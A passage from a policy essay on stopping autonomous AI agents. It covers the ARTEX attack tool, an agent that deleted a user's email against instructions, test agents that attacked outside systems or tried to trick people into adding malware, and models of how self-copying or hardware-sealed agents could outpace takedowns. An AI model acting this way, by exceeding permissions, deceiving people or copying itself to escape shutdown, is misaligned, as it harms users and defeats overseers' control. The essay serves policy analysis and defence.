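The evidence on tracing is more encouraging for ARTEX, the attack framework in the FBI's warning of 13 November. ARTEX uses several agents to turn a plain instruction into the steps of an intrusion, and connects to whichever outside model the user chooses. The FBI examined installations that attackers controlled and found mostly Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. Attackers chose them because they were capable and cheap, and had no visible safeguards when users described the work as security testing, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026).

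Investigators still connected several campaigns to the groups behind them, so using agents doesn't make people untraceable. Microsoft attributed an October attack through the backup company ConnectWise to Storm-0940, a group aligned with China. In South Korea, police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). Most of the attacks used ARTEX, and the attackers stole about 8.2 million records.

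These successes required a police force or a company that monitors a large part of the internet, and the crimes were big enough to justify the effort. Neither would investigate for a shopkeeper who has lost €40 to a false deadline. Naming a foreign espionage group is also not the same as finding a person whom a court can punish. And the cases we hear about are the ones that investigators solve, so we can't use them to estimate what share of attacks is ever traced.

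Reports can also overstate the damage. The ConnectWise attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' systems, and the security firm Huntress confirmed that at least 162 of those customers, about 7 percent, were compromised. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) says the attackers gained access to more than 2,250.

### Stopping an agent when somebody is in charge

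An operator who wants to stop an agent may still fail to do it in time. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X that her OpenClaw agent had begun deleting her email although she had told it to ask before acting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. By her account, the inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation and lost her instruction.

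Yue is an expert, and she was watching a single agent that was close enough to run to. If Pellworth's ten employees had to stop 400 agents by hand, at half a minute per agent, they would need 20 minutes. If each agent acted once every ten seconds until someone stopped it, the fleet would take about 24,000 more actions in that time. A single switch that cuts off the harness or its credentials would prevent most of those actions, but Yue's experience shows why the switch should not rely on sending the agent another message.

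Several agents have broken out of tests while remaining under the physical control of the organisation running the test. Haggstrom's *Going rogue* recounts a debate among commentators over whether OpenAI's agents "went rogue" when they attacked Hugging Face. The agents kept running on OpenAI's computers, which matters more for stopping them. Models that AISI tested in August also remained under physical control when they tried to trick people into adding malware to an open-source project, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. In both cases the agents reached outside systems and could have done serious damage there, but the organisation running the test could still switch them off once it noticed.

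If no responsible person controlled the computers an agent ran on, the hosting company could still stop an agent with no copies by shutting down one server. If the agent had copies, stopping it would depend on whether hosting companies could shut them down faster than it made new ones.

### When copies appear faster than defenders remove them

Qu and colleagues express the condition for an agent's survival through copying as

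λ(spawn) > λ(takedown),

where λ(spawn) is the rate at which new working copies appear and λ(takedown) is the rate at which defenders remove them. A copy counts only if it works, so it needs a server, a model and enough money to pay for both.

Suppose an agent has 100 copies and each makes a new one every ten days on average, so the population grows by 10 percent a day before removals. The table shows what happens if defenders remove a fixed share of the copies each day.

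| Share removed each day | Copies after 30 days | Copies after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 181 | About 138,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 100 |
| 12% | 55 | None |

A small difference in the speed of removal determines whether the agent disappears or spreads widely. But the need to cover costs would slow its growth long before the end of the year. An agent on a cheap model must earn $8.72 a day to break even, as calculated earlier, so 138,000 copies would need to earn $1.2 million a day while competing with one another for customers.

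Defenders may also be limited to removing a fixed number of copies a day, rather than a fixed share. If they can remove ten a day, they would hold a population of 100 steady. A population of 80 would be gone within 17 days, while one of 120 would pass 200 in the same period. Catching the agent early would then matter more than almost anything done later. The defenders' best hope would be a weakness common to every copy, such as a shared wallet or a single model provider, that let them stop many copies at once.

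No published case shows an agent winning this race by itself, and the nearest comparisons involve people. ARTEX's developer removed it from GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse. Other people had already copied it, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed to the internet, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks, Hospitals* (2026). SecurityScorecard counted 3,783 on 25 November. Both counts show that the tool stayed online after the original was taken down. They come from different searches, so they don't prove that use more than doubled in a few weeks, and some of the panels may belong to honest security testers.

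A campaign that Amazon observed in October and early November came closer to an agent that supports itself. ARTEX agents hunted for keys to commercial AI models, and the attackers used the stolen keys to pay for the model that ran further hunts. Amazon attributed this activity with only moderate confidence and could not confirm the successes the agents reported. Such an operation continues as long as it finds working keys faster than their owners and the providers cancel them. People still ran the campaign, but it suggests that an agent might cover its largest cost by theft long before it could do so by honest work.

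### What sealed hardware changes

Some agents run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer chip that hides a program's data even from the computer's owner. An agent can create the secret keys to its wallet and accounts there, and the hardware hides them from the person who deployed the agent, as with Spore.fun's agents. According to Hu and Fangting, the hardware also stops anyone from inspecting the agent's memory or signing a payment in its place.

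This would defeat several ordinary enforcement methods. Police who found the server could not read the agent's notes to learn what it had done. A court could order the deployer, if still alive, to hand over the wallet, but the deployer would not have the key.

Whoever owns the computer running a sealed agent can still unplug it, which stops the agent for good if it has no copy or backup elsewhere. A sealed agent becomes hard to stop when its records are also on a blockchain, which thousands of independent computers store, and other hosts are willing to run it. Hu and Fangting give the example of The DAO, an automated investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain. In 2016 Ethereum's users had to change the whole network to halt it, and they disagreed sharply about whether they should.

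Hu and Fangting then imagine a rule, dated 2035, that every agent on a blockchain must have a human owner and a named human heir. They tested it as a game, using language models to help them take turns improving the rule and attacking it. In one attack, someone fakes an owner's death to steal the agent. In the last round, an agent hires people to pass identity checks for it, creates an owner who doesn't exist, and becomes its own heir. Each fix required another registrar or court. The scenario is fictional and isn't evidence of how likely such an attack is, but it shows a weakness in rules that require only a human name on a form.

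### Options for shutting down an unowned agent

Work on this subject so far consists mainly of proposals that have not been tried on a live agent. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in how software rents servers, making fully automated participation in markets more expensive, and checking for a human in sensitive settings. They would also let authorities freeze or seize an agent's funds, and keep people liable if they materially helped to deploy the agent or benefited from its deployment.

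Hu and Fangting expect that if nobody can switch an agent off, control will move to the services around it. Websites could stop listing the agent, data services could refuse its requests, and companies that issue stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency, could freeze its balance. Hu and Fangting compare this to quarantine, since the agent would still exist but would have trouble earning or spending. Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet itself, so a freeze would work only where a company issues the coin or exchanges it for something else. An agent could choose other coins, but it would have fewer places to spend them.

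Qu and colleagues argue that control by cloud companies and governments would make self-sovereign agents rarer but not impossible. That seems right, but making them rarer would help a good deal. If a hundred people each tried to release such an agent and hosting companies removed 95 of the agents within a day, the authorities could concentrate on the other five. Qu and colleagues counter that a few persistent agents could still have a large effect, as early computer viruses did.

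More drastic measures, such as disconnecting a large data centre, would also stop hospitals, shops and payment systems that rely on it. A government would be more willing to take them if supplies of food, medicine and electricity could survive the interruption, so investing in backup systems would help, even those unrelated to AI. The government would also need to know how the agent was behaving, because one caught in a faulty loop calls for a much milder response than one that hides and copies itself.

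### Which assumptions hold up

Supporters of regulating the labs assume that most dangerous activity passes through a lab or depends on one. The Index supports this for commercial products, since nearly all 30 used GPT, Claude or Gemini. ARTEX weakens it for criminals, who mostly chose DeepSeek. However, the framework can also use Claude and GPT, and a provider can cancel a stolen key. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could identify and contain its own fleet within days, but it did not notice the agents' plans beforehand. A rule that relies on labs to monitor other people's fleets would require better monitoring than that.

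Operator liability depends on operators making choices and on victims being able to find them. Many OpenClaw owners seem to have kept the default settings. A court could still hold them responsible for that, and the threat of liability might lead some of them to check their settings, but a safer default would probably have helped more in February. The South Korean arrests show that police can find operators when the harm is large, but Shambaugh's experience suggests that a victim of a smaller wrong may have to wait for the operator to confess.

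Services seem best able to oversee agents that need them continuously. A cloud company can correct a template that thousands of customers use, and a host can shut down a server. GitHub had much less control, because attackers needed to download ARTEX only once. Banks, brokers and email providers are more like the cloud company, so Pellworth would still have to behave well enough to keep its accounts with them, even though it has its own hardware and model.

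Those who want no special regime can fairly say that existing law gave authorities some power to act. The Dutch authority had powers it could use against a business that handled personal data badly, and the South Korean police did not need a register of agents. Opponents of a special regime also assume that people will adapt, but the evidence for this is weaker. Most of the panels that SecurityScorecard examined lacked the free fixes OpenClaw had published on 29 January. Ball's plan for admitting unowned agents to legal trade depends on agents valuing an identity they can't easily replace, but an agent that can hire people to pass identity checks could buy a new one.
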